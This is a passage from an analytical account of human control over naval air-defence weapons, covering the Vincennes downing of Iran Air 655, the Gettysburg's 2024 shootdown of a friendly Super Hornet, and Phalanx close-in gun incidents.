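On the Vincennes, only the captain and the tactical action officer, who ran the fight for the captain, could release weapons. The log of button presses shows that the missiles needed human consent.

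### The rules on the morning of 3 July

The US Navy had been escorting tankers in the Persian Gulf since 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, revised rules of engagement did not require commanders to wait to be shot at before firing.

According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the rules required positive identification before a ship declared an aircraft hostile and engaged it. The only exception was self-defense, which required only a belief that the aircraft showed hostile intent. Under a separate order, ships had to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", so an airliner leaving an Iranian airport was presumed hostile until further evidence showed otherwise. Early that morning, a commander had declared a "missiles tight" zone for carrier aircraft but canceled it eight minutes later.

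Iranian gunboats were challenging merchant ships near the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery. The Vincennes went to investigate, and at 9:45 a.m. local time its helicopter reported taking fire from one group of boats. The captain, Will Rogers III, later asked permission to engage boats closing on the two ships. Both ships opened fire at 10:13. The fight took the Vincennes into Iranian territorial waters.

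### Seven minutes

Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian military also used, at 10:17, which was 27 minutes late. The Vincennes's radar detected it 47 miles away at 900 feet, and an operator gave it the prescribed "assumed enemy" label. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that the anti-air warfare coordinator, the officer at the main air defense console, had a sailor check the airline schedule. The sailor did not find the flight, partly because of the dark room, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the delay.

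It was reasonable to suspect a fighter at that hour. The next scheduled airliner was due to leave at 12:40, and Iranian F-14s had flown patrols from the same airfield on three of the previous four days, starting at about 10:30.

At 10:20 the identification supervisor reported a reply in Mode 2, a military form of IFF, with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner had not sent this reply. The supervisor's equipment picked up replies from a set distance, and this setting did not move with the selected track. The supervisor had selected the airliner over Bandar Abbas and left the setting unchanged for almost 90 seconds, so the equipment was still picking up replies from the airport after the airliner had left. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, and Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply. The main Aegis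 record for this track never contained a Mode 2 reply, only the civilian code 6760. But someone tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen, and most people in the room treated the identification as settled.

In the same minute one of the ship's two guns jammed. The tactical action officer turned the ship hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks.

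At 10:21 the Vincennes told the task force commander in Bahrain that it intended to shoot down an F-14 at 20 miles unless the plane turned away. The commander agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. Around then an officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment.

The aircraft came within 20 miles of the ship at 10:22. Rogers held fire because the ship had detected no fighter radar from the aircraft. At about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator, an enlisted operator who kept the air picture, began reporting over the internal circuit that the aircraft was losing altitude. Rogers decided to fire about 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report and turned the firing key at 10:24:05. Two missiles left the ship at 10:24:22 and hit the airliner 21 seconds later, eight miles from the ship, as it climbed through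 13,500 feet inside its assigned air corridor.

### Why the airliner did not answer

The Vincennes sent many of its warnings on a military distress frequency that the airliner could not receive. Fogarty counts five warnings on that frequency and four on the civilian distress frequency. Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Airbus A300B2-203 EP-IBU, Sunday 3 July 1988* summarizes the investigation by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, and gives seven military and three civilian. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency, because they were busy with the climb and with two air traffic control stations.

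Even if the pilots heard the warnings, they might not have realized that a call to an "unidentified aircraft" on a given course was meant for them. ICAO found that only one challenge was specific to the airliner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*. This was probably the last challenge, which the frigate USS Sides sent less than a minute before the launch and which included the aircraft's transponder code.

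The Vincennes also could not hear the pilots talking to air traffic control. Each US ship in the Gulf had only one suitable radio, which stayed on the distress frequency, and changing its preset frequencies could take an hour or more.

The crew missed evidence in the ship's own broadcast warnings that the aircraft was climbing. The warnings gave its altitude as 4,000 feet at 10:19, 7,000 feet at 10:21, and 10,000 feet at 10:22.

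### A descent that never happened

The recorded data show a continuous climb, but several members of the crew remembered something else:

| Distance from the ship | Altitude in the Aegis data | Altitude an operator recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 22 miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 miles (launch) | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

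The right-hand column combines the testimony of three operators. Some of their memories are probably of events after the hit. Fogarty found that 33 seconds after the first missile struck, the airliner did pass through 7,800 feet as it fell toward the sea. But faulty memory can't explain the reports Rogers heard before he turned the key.

The U.S. Department of Defense adopted the idea of "scenario fulfillment" from a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist whom Fogarty's team had asked for help. Under stress, people who are convinced that an event is under way may unconsciously distort what they see to fit it. The tactical information coordinator had no doubt that the aircraft was an F-14 on an attack run. The coordinator's display would have shown the altitude rising, yet the coordinator reported a descent at every gap in the conversation, eventually yelling. The coordinator also saw the officer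 at the main air defense console as weak and took the lead, and the others accepted the reports.

This theory explains well why nobody questioned the reported descent. It is weaker at explaining why the descent was reported in the first place, since strong expectations could account for almost any misreading. The medical experts also arrived after the hearings had closed. Ding writes in *Machine Failing* that later studies undermined the theory and put more weight on information overload and awkward displays.

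Fogarty suggested a simpler mistake, that the coordinator may have read out the range and been understood to mean altitude, or may have confused the two numbers on the display. The reported rate of descent supports this. General George Crist, who reviewed the report as head of US Central Command, gave it as 1,000 feet per mile, which is exactly the rate a listener would infer from hearing the range in miles as altitude in thousands of feet (11,000 feet at 11 miles, 10,000 feet at 10 miles). The mistake would also have been hard to notice at first, because the airliner was 12 miles away and at 12,370 feet at the start of the last minute.

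The third explanation concerns a missing display. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the main Aegis contractor, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system. In the 1970s Jaffe argued for an indicator of how fast a track's altitude was changing and, by his own account, ended up screaming at his boss about it. RCA did not include one. An operator therefore had to remember or write down two readings and compare them:

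rate of climb = (later altitude − earlier altitude) / time between readings.

The Aegis data put Flight 655 at 11,230 feet at a range of 16 miles and 12,370 feet at 12 miles. At 380 knots the aircraft covered those four miles in about 38 seconds, so it was climbing at about 1,800 feet a minute. An operator had to do this simple arithmetic while talking on a voice circuit in a heeling ship with guns firing. The crew needed to know only whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, which an arrow on the screen would have shown them.

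Jaffe blamed the way the Navy bought the system. RCA wrote the requirements, and the Navy reviewed them in one meeting of a few hours. This was an early example of operator feedback coming late, which Ding also finds in Patriot. Tests at sea might have exposed the problem, but government auditors reported weeks after the shootdown that crews could often guess when a test threat would appear and from which direction. The missing indicator explains why correcting the report that the aircraft was descending took more effort than repeating it, but not why someone first made that report.

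### Track number 4474

The last explanation involves a change of track number. The Vincennes first labeled the airliner track 4474, while the Sides, which shared radar data with the Vincennes over a computer link, labeled it 4131. At 10:18 the Vincennes's system merged the two tracks under 4131, which freed 4474. At 10:21 the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link and used 4474 for a US aircraft more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman.

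*Machine Failing* recounts that Captain Kristen Dotterway used evidence like this to reconstruct how the crew could have gone wrong. In this reconstruction, someone who still knew the airliner as 4474 asked the computer about 4474 and got data for the other aircraft, which was descending to land on a carrier. The crew would then have been reading accurate data about the wrong aircraft. Ding adds that the system should at least have alerted operators when it changed an aircraft's number.

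The recorded data support part of this. At about 10:22, an operator on the Vincennes selected track 4474 for five seconds and would have seen a speed of 448 knots. After the shootdown, the ship reported that its target had been flying at 445 knots, although the system had recorded the airliner at about 385. The similarity suggests that the reported speed came from track 4474 but does not prove it. The ship's report paired that speed with an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner reached only after the hit, so the speed may instead have come from the falling aircraft.

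Fogarty concluded that there was no track mix-up on the link because no two aircraft had the same number at the same time. This doesn't refute Dotterway, whose account requires only that a number passed from one aircraft to another. A better objection is that the system dropped the second 4474 about 40 seconds after the operator selected it, before the coordinator reported a descent inside 15 miles. The wrong number could have caused the first impression of a descent, which two operators placed at around 20 miles, but not the later reports.

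The recordings can't show which explanation is correct, because they did not capture what Rogers and the senior officers selected at their own consoles. The most plausible reading combines the explanations, so that a false IFF reply led the crew to expect an attack, a glance at the wrong track or number suggested a descent, and the displays made the error hard to see.

### What USS Sides saw

The Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes, and its crew tracked the same airliner on their own radar. They saw the aircraft climb, read its civilian transponder code, and heard no answer to the warnings. Their captain, Commander David Carlson, judged the aircraft no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane in the west.

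Carlson gave the U.S. Department of Defense four reasons: the aircraft's path would not bring it close to the Sides, an F-14 had little ability to attack ships, the aircraft was not using a fighter's radar, and earlier flights had been harmless. The second reason shows that he still thought the aircraft might be an F-14. He reached the right decision without knowing what the aircraft was, by considering its capabilities and behavior. Some of the Sides's crew recognized it as an Iranian airliner and said they had told the tactical action officer, who did not recall being told.

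The comparison is not entirely fair to Rogers, because the Sides was not in a gunfight and the airliner was flying toward the Vincennes and past the Sides. US intelligence had also warned that Iran might be adapting F-14s to attack ships. But Rogers could have gotten the same altitude and transponder code from the Vincennes's own consoles. The ship's computers were sending the correct, rising altitude to other ships while its crew reported a descent.

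### Four people consented

At least four people had to approve the launch or help carry it out. The task force commander agreed to it, and Rogers turned the key. The anti-air warfare coordinator then had to select the missile, and the missile system supervisor had to press a final button after asking the coordinator to confirm the order aloud. If Rogers, the coordinator, or the supervisor had done nothing, no missile would have launched.

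The log shows that the system would not fire until the crew had completed the required steps. In the last two minutes, the supervisor pressed the button requesting a guidance radar more than 20 times without success, because the coordinator had not completed the earlier steps. The coordinator repeatedly pressed "engage" while the console was prompting for a choice of weapon. The safeguard of semi-automatic mode worked as designed, but the crew kept trying until they had completed the steps and fired.

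The four consents added little protection because their errors had a common source, as with the two Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile in 2003. The commander in Bahrain had no usable live data link and had only the Vincennes's reports to go on. Rogers was watching the gunboats and relied on a senior air warfare officer for the air picture. That officer passed on a report that the aircraft was descending but did not look at the console in front of him, which Crist noted would have shown it climbing. Rogers had moved this officer, the ship's best at air defense, to the seat beside his own. An inexperienced officer took over the main air defense console, and in Crist's view the ship lost its double check.

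The reviewers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have decided whether Rogers fired, because the aircraft was approaching, silent and close. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the Aegis data, he might not have fired. Crist and Fogarty have the better case. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, Rogers already believed it was a silent F-14 approaching, but he held fire. By the time he turned the key, it was closer and his crew were telling him that it was descending. The shorter distance alone may have changed his mind, but a correct report of a steady climb would have given him a reason to keep waiting.

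Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that human control over a weapon requires people to understand how the system works, understand the situation, and be able to question the machine's output. Rogers had full authority not to fire, but he did not understand the situation. For the Vincennes, the third condition must also cover reports from people, because the crew's reports most needed questioning and data from the Aegis system could have corrected them.

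Aegis could also have destroyed the airliner in automatic mode, so the crew's mistakes don't show that the decision to fire should have been left to the system. Under the doctrine statement quoted above, Aegis would not have engaged an aircraft flying at 380 knots. But it would have fired under a statement to engage any approaching track labeled "assumed enemy", because an operator had given the airliner that label under a standing order. The mistaken belief that the airliner was descending would have played no part in an automatic decision, but the mistaken presumption that it was hostile still could have.

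### What the Navy changed

Crowe's first public account repeated false information from the engagement, describing an aircraft diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, published when Fogarty's findings came out. The Pentagon cleared Rogers and the crew. Crist had censured one officer for failing to verify the reports passed to the captain, but the Secretary of Defense ordered the censure withdrawn. In March 1989, ICAO's governing council deplored the "errors in identification" behind the loss, according to ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992).

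Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement. He asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to make the IFF equipment follow the selected track, which would have prevented the false F-14 reply. Crowe went further and asked for a display of "ascending" or "descending", close to what Jaffe had wanted more than a decade earlier. Fogarty also proposed missile exercises in which some drones would fly like airliners and send airliners' codes, so that crews would practice not firing. Crist promised to correct the order that made every track from Iran an assumed enemy.

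The most far-reaching reform was Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research program that the Navy set up in response to the shootdown and ran through most of the 1990s. Its psychologists studied how naval teams dealt with ambiguous aircraft in simulated air defense fights. They developed training that taught team members to pass on information before being asked and to review their own mistakes afterwards. They also built a prototype display that plotted a track's recent history and listed the evidence for and against treating it as a threat. Such a display would have shown Flight 655 as a rising line and listed its climb and civilian code as evidence against an attack.

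## USS Gettysburg and the Super Hornets, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 surface-to-air missiles at two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected, and the other narrowly missed the second jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

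The Navy released its 152-page investigation on 4 December 2025. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) describes it as the most heavily redacted of four reports on accidents during the Truman's deployment. The Navy blacked out the names of those responsible, any punishments, and many of the conclusions.

### The return to the carrier

The Truman and its escorts formed a strike group, which had been in the Red Sea for about a week to counter attacks on shipping by the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen. The Gettysburg, which ran the group's air defense, had rejoined only three days earlier, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

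The group launched its first strike on Houthi positions on the evening of 21 December. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. The group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones and had reports of more drones in the air, according to a US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the change surprised him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern, according to Marine Corps Times.

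As the jets flew back, the crew in the Gettysburg's combat information center was changing shifts, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. The radar on the group's E-2D early warning plane and the cruiser's IFF were both faulty. The jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and observers on board believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

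The Gettysburg fired at 11:25 p.m. GMT at a jet that had been refueling other aircraft. The jet's crew saw the launch and assumed the missile was chasing a drone, but ejected when the missile turned toward them. A second jet was about a minute behind. Its crew saw the explosion and then another missile turning toward them, and the pilot lit the afterburners while keeping a hand on the ejection handle. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

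### Consent on the ship, veto above it

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), does not give the weapons control status or the Aegis mode. The detailed accounts of the redacted report in TWZ and Marine Corps Times also omit both, and they do not identify who recommended firing.

Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, described the firing rules in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a Station HYPO blog post from early 2025. He relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the investigation came out. Eyer says the group was under "Air Warning Red", meaning under attack, and that ships in this situation must kill anything "not positively identified as friendly". This rule matches the definition of weapons free, but Eyer doesn't name the weapons control status, which is ordered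 separately from an air raid warning.

The weapons control status may not have mattered much, because the crew believed the tracks were incoming missiles. That belief would have given them grounds to fire in self-defense under any status, as in the Tornado's case.

Gettysburg's Aegis system was probably in a semi-automatic mode. The investigation treats each launch as the captain's decision, and the ship targeted a third aircraft without firing. In the fully automatic mode, Auto-Special, someone would have had to intervene to prevent the ship from firing at that aircraft. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a captain is also responsible for what the ship does automatically.

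The strike group, by contrast, controlled the cruiser through what Eyer describes as "command by negation", in which the admiral in charge watches the battle and overrules subordinates when necessary. The Gettysburg could therefore fire unless the admiral or the admiral's battle watch captain stopped it.

At 11:25, the strike group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that had been labeled a cruise missile. Someone then said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." According to the investigation, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, so others may have tried to intervene.

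The investigation found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. That would have required a very quick reaction, since both missiles had launched by 11:26. A slightly later order might still have helped, because "hold fire" also covers missiles already in flight. The rest of the five minutes mattered mainly for the third aircraft. During that time, only the cruiser crew's own decision not to fire protected it.

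### How a friendly jet became a missile

A modern carrier group has many ways to recognize its own aircraft, but most of them failed or went unused that night:

| Source of identification | What it normally provides | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF | A coded reply from the aircraft | Failed intermittently, unknown to the operators on duty | TWZ |
| Link 16, the data link between ships and aircraft | The aircraft's own report of its position and identity | Degraded for weeks, and down for about three hours that evening | TWZ, Marine Corps Times |
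| Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) | A shared picture built from several units' radars | Down | Station HYPO |
| The ship's radar | An unbroken track | Reduced coverage until shortly before the launches | TWZ |
| E-2D aircraft | A second radar view from above | Radar trouble | TWZ, The Aviationist |
| Return plan | Expected routes and times | Poorly understood on the cruiser | The Aviationist |
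| Electronic warfare equipment | Recognition of the jet's radar signals | Recognized the jet, but the report got stuck in the computer | Station HYPO |

The IFF failure is the hardest to explain, because the Navy had added a safeguard for this situation. Mode 5, the successor to the encrypted Mode 4, includes a query that a ship sends just before firing. An aircraft can answer it even with its Mode 5 equipment on standby, according to DOT&E's *Mark XIIA IFF*. Eyer says the Gettysburg's missile system sends this query automatically and won't fire at a target that gives a valid reply.

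The safeguard works only if the reply reaches the computer that controls the shot. In Station HYPO, Eyer blames the part of Aegis that receives IFF data. He says it was delivered with faults that nobody told the crew about, which sometimes delayed Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports, and reports from the electronic warfare equipment. Faults in one subsystem could therefore cause three seemingly independent checks to fail.

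The Navy later confirmed part of this account. Operators told investigators about several kinds of intermittent IFF fault on the Gettysburg, including one in which Mode 5 data did not appear. A Navy surface warfare officer told reporters that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems was "not just a cruiser issue". But Eyer's conclusion that the shootdown was "inevitable" is too strong, because he also writes that at least one operator on the Gettysburg received a valid reply from the jet.

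By his account, that identification disappeared when the ship reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter. When the radar picked up the jet again, someone labeled it a "Vampire", the Navy's word for an incoming hostile missile. An identification belongs to a track, and it may not carry over when the radar starts a new track for the same aircraft.

The gap in coverage may also have made the jet look more like a missile. Because of the earth's curvature, a ship's radar can't see a low object until it is fairly close. With heights in meters, the approximate maximum range in kilometers is

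range = 4.1 × (√radar height + √target height).

A radar 16 meters above the sea can detect a missile flying at 9 meters from about 29 kilometers away, and a jet at 400 meters from about 98 kilometers. At 15 kilometers a minute, the missile would arrive in less than two minutes and the jet in more than six. A jet that suddenly appears at close range is therefore suspicious, unless the operator remembers that the radar wasn't looking in that direction a moment earlier. These heights and this speed are illustrative, and the public accounts don't say how far away the jets were when the ship detected them again.

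The jets' direction of flight also did little to distinguish them from missiles. A pilot landing on a carrier descends toward it, and an anti-ship missile may also approach at low altitude. The Gettysburg's crew had no clue as simple as the airliner's steady climb in 1988.

This made the mistaken belief that all friendly aircraft had landed especially dangerous. Suppose h hostile missiles and f friendly aircraft without a working identification are equally likely to appear as an unknown track. The chance that such a track is hostile is

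p = h / (h + f).

If the crew believes f is zero, it will take every unknown track for a missile. With one missile and the three friendly aircraft that the ship targeted, p would be only 25%. A missing IFF reply would have been weak evidence of a missile if the crew had known that the equipment was failing and jets were still returning.

### What people on other consoles knew

The investigation found that operators across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The Washington Times (2025) reports that "multiple data points" should have shown the Gettysburg's crew that the jets were friendly. The operators who had just come on duty did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning.

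The Navy expects "forceful backup" from its crews, meaning that a sailor who sees a mistake keeps speaking up until someone responds. Investigators found too little of this on the cruiser. Breaking Defense adds that people throughout the chain of command relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

Eyer gives examples that the Navy has not publicly confirmed. The operator who received the valid IFF reply could have stopped the engagement but did not. Another operator, who recognized the jet from its radar signals, reported it by pressing a button and apparently never said it aloud. On the carrier, someone announced over the air defense circuit that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough for the warning to get through. If these examples are accurate, people objected, but nobody made sure the captain heard.

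Business Insider reports that crew fatigue may have played a role and that there seemed to be confusion over whether the Houthi attack had ended. According to the investigation, physical and psychological factors may also have reduced the operators' understanding of the situation.

### How much was the captain's fault?

The investigation blamed Hodges, the captain, most heavily. It found that he had "low situational awareness" and that the team in the combat information center could not help him regain it. It called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and wrong given all the information available to him. The report also says he could have understood and reduced the risks from the faulty equipment and the crew's weak skills.

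Hodges's defense relies on findings in the same report. Earlier actions and decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The Navy had planned ten days of joint training at sea before the deployment but cut it to two because it was short of refueling ships on the East Coast. One strike group official told investigators that there was no time to find out what did not work and try something else.

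The cruiser Gettysburg took no part in planning the strike on 21 December, although it was responsible for the carrier group's air defense. The carrier's air wing prepared an air defense briefing that didn't reach every unit or get full approval from the air and missile defense commander. Procedural identification was an obvious fallback when IFF failed, but many operators didn't know when and where friendly aircraft would return.

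The standard of "information available" also needs care, because information on one operator's screen isn't usefully available to the captain if the operator doesn't report it or the computer doesn't deliver it. Hawley's warning about hindsight bias in the 2003 F/A-18 case applies here too.

Even so, the finding against Hodges seems fair. He knew that more friendly jets than planned were defending the group, and had been worried enough to call his superiors. The ship's IFF had failed repeatedly during the deployment, which a captain responsible for air defense should have known. These were reasons to check by voice whether every jet had landed before treating an unidentified track near the carrier as a missile. The system faults explain why the jet looked unfamiliar, but they don't fully excuse firing without that check, unless the apparent missile was too close to leave time for it.

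His superiors shared the responsibility. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group's equipment and skills. In Station HYPO, Eyer goes further and says that the Navy had too few cruisers to hold the Gettysburg back, so it certified the ship for deployment despite a performance that it would once have failed. The investigation's findings on training are consistent with this, but they don't establish that the ship should have failed.

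Hodges left the command in January 2025. In some accounts, the Navy "relieved" him, which can mean a dismissal or a routine replacement. The Washington Times writes that he had completed a standard two-year tour, and Eyer says the Navy did not fire him. A senior Navy officer told reporters the Navy had taken accountability actions but refused to describe them.

### Thirty-six years after the Vincennes

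The Gettysburg had the latest version of Aegis, according to American Homefront Project (2025), and technology that the Vincennes lacked in 1988, including Mode 5 and aircraft that report their own positions over Link 16. When these systems work, they can identify a friendly military jet without anyone interpreting its altitude or checking an airline schedule. They don't help with an airliner, which carries neither. The new equipment also changed how identification could fail. The Vincennes's computers had the correct data, which the crew misread, while the Gettysburg's systems failed to deliver some of the data that would have identified the jets. The human failures had changed much less. On both ships the crew settled on a false explanation during an attack, the captain relied on a team that could not correct it, and warnings from people who doubted the target's identity had no effect.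 The Navy's post-1988 training was meant to make sailors share such information without being asked, but the investigation of the 2024 incident found the same weakness.

### Repairs to Aegis and to training

By December 2025, the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. More than 30 of its surface ships had taken part in the fighting in the region, which exposed other software faults. The surface warfare officer who spoke to reporters said the Navy was "on a path" to clearing the backlog. The Navy had also started 15 training initiatives and set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to apply lessons from such accidents to future training. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of units and commands.

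Well before the shootdown, DOT&E reported that the Pentagon planned to improve the last query that Aegis and Patriot send before firing, and to let units share Mode 5 identifications over Link 16. Sharing would help a ship whose own IFF misses a reply that another unit receives. It would help much less if the ship's computer also delayed the Link 16 message, the kind of failure Eyer describes.

Other navies in the Red Sea faced the same danger. Business Insider reports that in February 2024 a German warship mistakenly targeted a US MQ-9 Reaper drone, and that its missiles failed to reach the drone only because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

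Better software should make missing replies rarer, but crews also need to know when IFF has stopped working, because a friendly jet whose reply is lost looks the same to an operator as a missile that never replies. A clear warning on the console and a required report at every shift change would keep crews informed. They would also give operators coming on shift on a night like this one a reason to ask the carrier which aircraft were still in the air.

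## Phalanx ship guns with automatic fire on and off

If an anti-ship missile gets past a warship's own missiles, the ship may have only a gun left to stop it. On most US warships this is Phalanx, a 20-millimeter gun with its own radar that can find, track and fire at a missile without a human decision. The US Navy developed it in the late 1970s, and crews can turn its automatic fire on or off. One ship's gun hit a friendly battleship while automatic fire was on, and another ship, which had it off, never fired at the two missiles that killed 37 of its crew.

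### Six seconds to impact

Phalanx carries out the whole engagement itself. FAS's *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)* lists the steps as search, detection, threat evaluation, acquisition, tracking, firing, destruction of the target, kill assessment and cease fire. The list does not include identification. The computer decides whether an object is a threat without determining whose it is, which suits a weapon for stopping missiles about to hit the ship.

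The U.S. Navy training manual *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2003) describes two main modes for Phalanx. In automatic mode, the computer selects the target, fires, and assesses whether the target has been destroyed, though an operator can break off the engagement. In manual mode, the computer does the same work up to a "recommend fire" indication, and the operator then fires the gun. Manual mode is control by consent, like Patriot's semi-automatic mode. A gun on standby won't fire until someone switches it to one of the two modes.

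The manual gives the gun's radar a search range of 5 nautical miles and a tracking range of 1. For one common type of round, NavWeaps gives a maximum effective range of 1,490 meters. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, puts the speed of Houthi cruise missiles at around 1,100 kilometers an hour, and some other anti-ship missiles fly at more than twice the speed of sound. These figures give the time left before impact:

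| Distance from the ship | Missile at 1,100 km/h | Missile at twice the speed of sound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nautical miles (search range) | 30 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 1 nautical mile (tracking range) | 6.1 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| 1,490 meters (effective range) | 4.9 seconds | 2.2 seconds |

Suppose the recommendation to fire appears when tracking begins, and the operator takes three seconds to react. The slower missile comes within effective range after 1.2 seconds, so the gun loses 1.8 of its 4.9 useful seconds. At the current maximum of 4,500 rounds a minute, that is about 135 rounds. The faster missile hits the ship before the operator presses the button. An alert operator who has followed the missile since it entered search range might do better against a single slow one, but the crew can't rely on that.

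Vetoing a shot is hardly more practical than approving one, because an operator who notices a mistake has the same few seconds to stop the gun. In *Close-in Weapons Systems*, written for the Navy, Kunstmann (2025) states that such guns exist to respond faster than people can. People therefore control Phalanx mostly by deciding when and where to turn on automatic fire.

### Fire at the wrong target

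On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles from the battleship USS Missouri, which was shelling an Iraqi-held island. The Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that draws missiles away from a ship. The Jarrett's Phalanx fired a short burst at the chaff, and about four rounds struck the Missouri. One went through a bulkhead and a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

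The Jarrett's gun opened fire on its own. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* states that the gun was in automatic mode and "malfunctioned", without explaining how. It places the burst during a real attack, in which a British destroyer shot down an Iraqi missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that afternoon, after the crew of the British destroyer HMS Exeter saw smoke from a burning oil well and warned of a missile. If the later time is right, a human false alarm led the Missouri to release chaff, which the Jarrett's gun then targeted as a threat. In both accounts, the gun was already set to fire by itself.

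Phalanx can do harm far beyond the range at which it can reliably protect a ship. NavWeaps gives the same round a maximum range of 5,500 meters, so stray rounds can land in an area almost 14 times as large as the one in which they are effective. The Missouri was in the outer part of that larger area, where rounds have lost most of their energy, and all but one of the rounds that hit the ship bounced off.

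During an exercise off Virginia in October 1989, the amphibious cargo ship USS El Paso fired its Phalanx at a target drone, and projectiles or fragments hit the assault ship USS Iwo Jima. They killed its navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injured another sailor. The Navy's first statements attributed both casualties to the El Paso's gun, but news reports that week did not say whether it had fired automatically or an operator had fired it. The accident is good evidence of the danger to nearby ships, but not of a fault in automatic mode.

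On 4 June 1996, west of Hawaii, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down a US Navy A-6E attack aircraft that was towing a target for the ship's Phalanx guns. Both airmen ejected and survived. According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the crew was supposed to identify the jet and then engage the target behind it, but aimed at the jet instead. Investigators first suspected a mechanical failure and later found human error. A person therefore probably fired the gun, although "human error" could also mean that someone turned on automatic fire too early.

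The length of the tow cable affects how easy the mistake was to avoid. US officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese official said the cable was only 100 meters long. At the jet's speed of 340 knots, a target 2.5 miles back would trail it by 23 seconds or more, enough time to keep the gun off until the jet had passed. At 100 meters, the gap would be about half a second, too short for an operator to rely on timing.

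### USS Stark: a gun on standby

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The ship did not fire in its own defense, and both missiles hit, killing 37 sailors.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the inquiry. The U.S. Navy (2018) released a copy of its report with the investigators' opinions blacked out but many of their findings of fact intact. They found that the Phalanx was on standby throughout the attack and that nobody put it in manual mode. But the captain, Glenn Brindel, said he had the gun in manual, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile*. The inquiry's finding is more reliable, because it drew on witnesses and technical evidence. Manual mode might not have helped, because a recommendation to fire would have appeared at an unattended position.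 The sailor who operated the gun had gone to the toilet about 19 minutes before the first missile hit.

The ship's rules of engagement permitted it to shoot. They gave the captain the right and the responsibility to defend the ship, and included the statement, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The Phalanx setting was much more restrictive than the commander's order. The opposite mismatch occurred in the 2003 shootdown of the Navy F/A-18, when Patriot fired although the officer had apparently meant only to prepare.

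The crew also had several warnings. Intelligence officers had told them that a deliberate attack was unlikely but that an Iraqi pilot might hit a US ship by mistake. The day before, Brindel had attended a briefing on recent Iraqi flights that followed the pattern of an attack on a ship. That evening, the destroyer USS Coontz repeatedly reported over the radio that this aircraft was flying such a pattern, and the Stark's combat information center was listening. Brindel told the tactical action officer to watch the aircraft closely.

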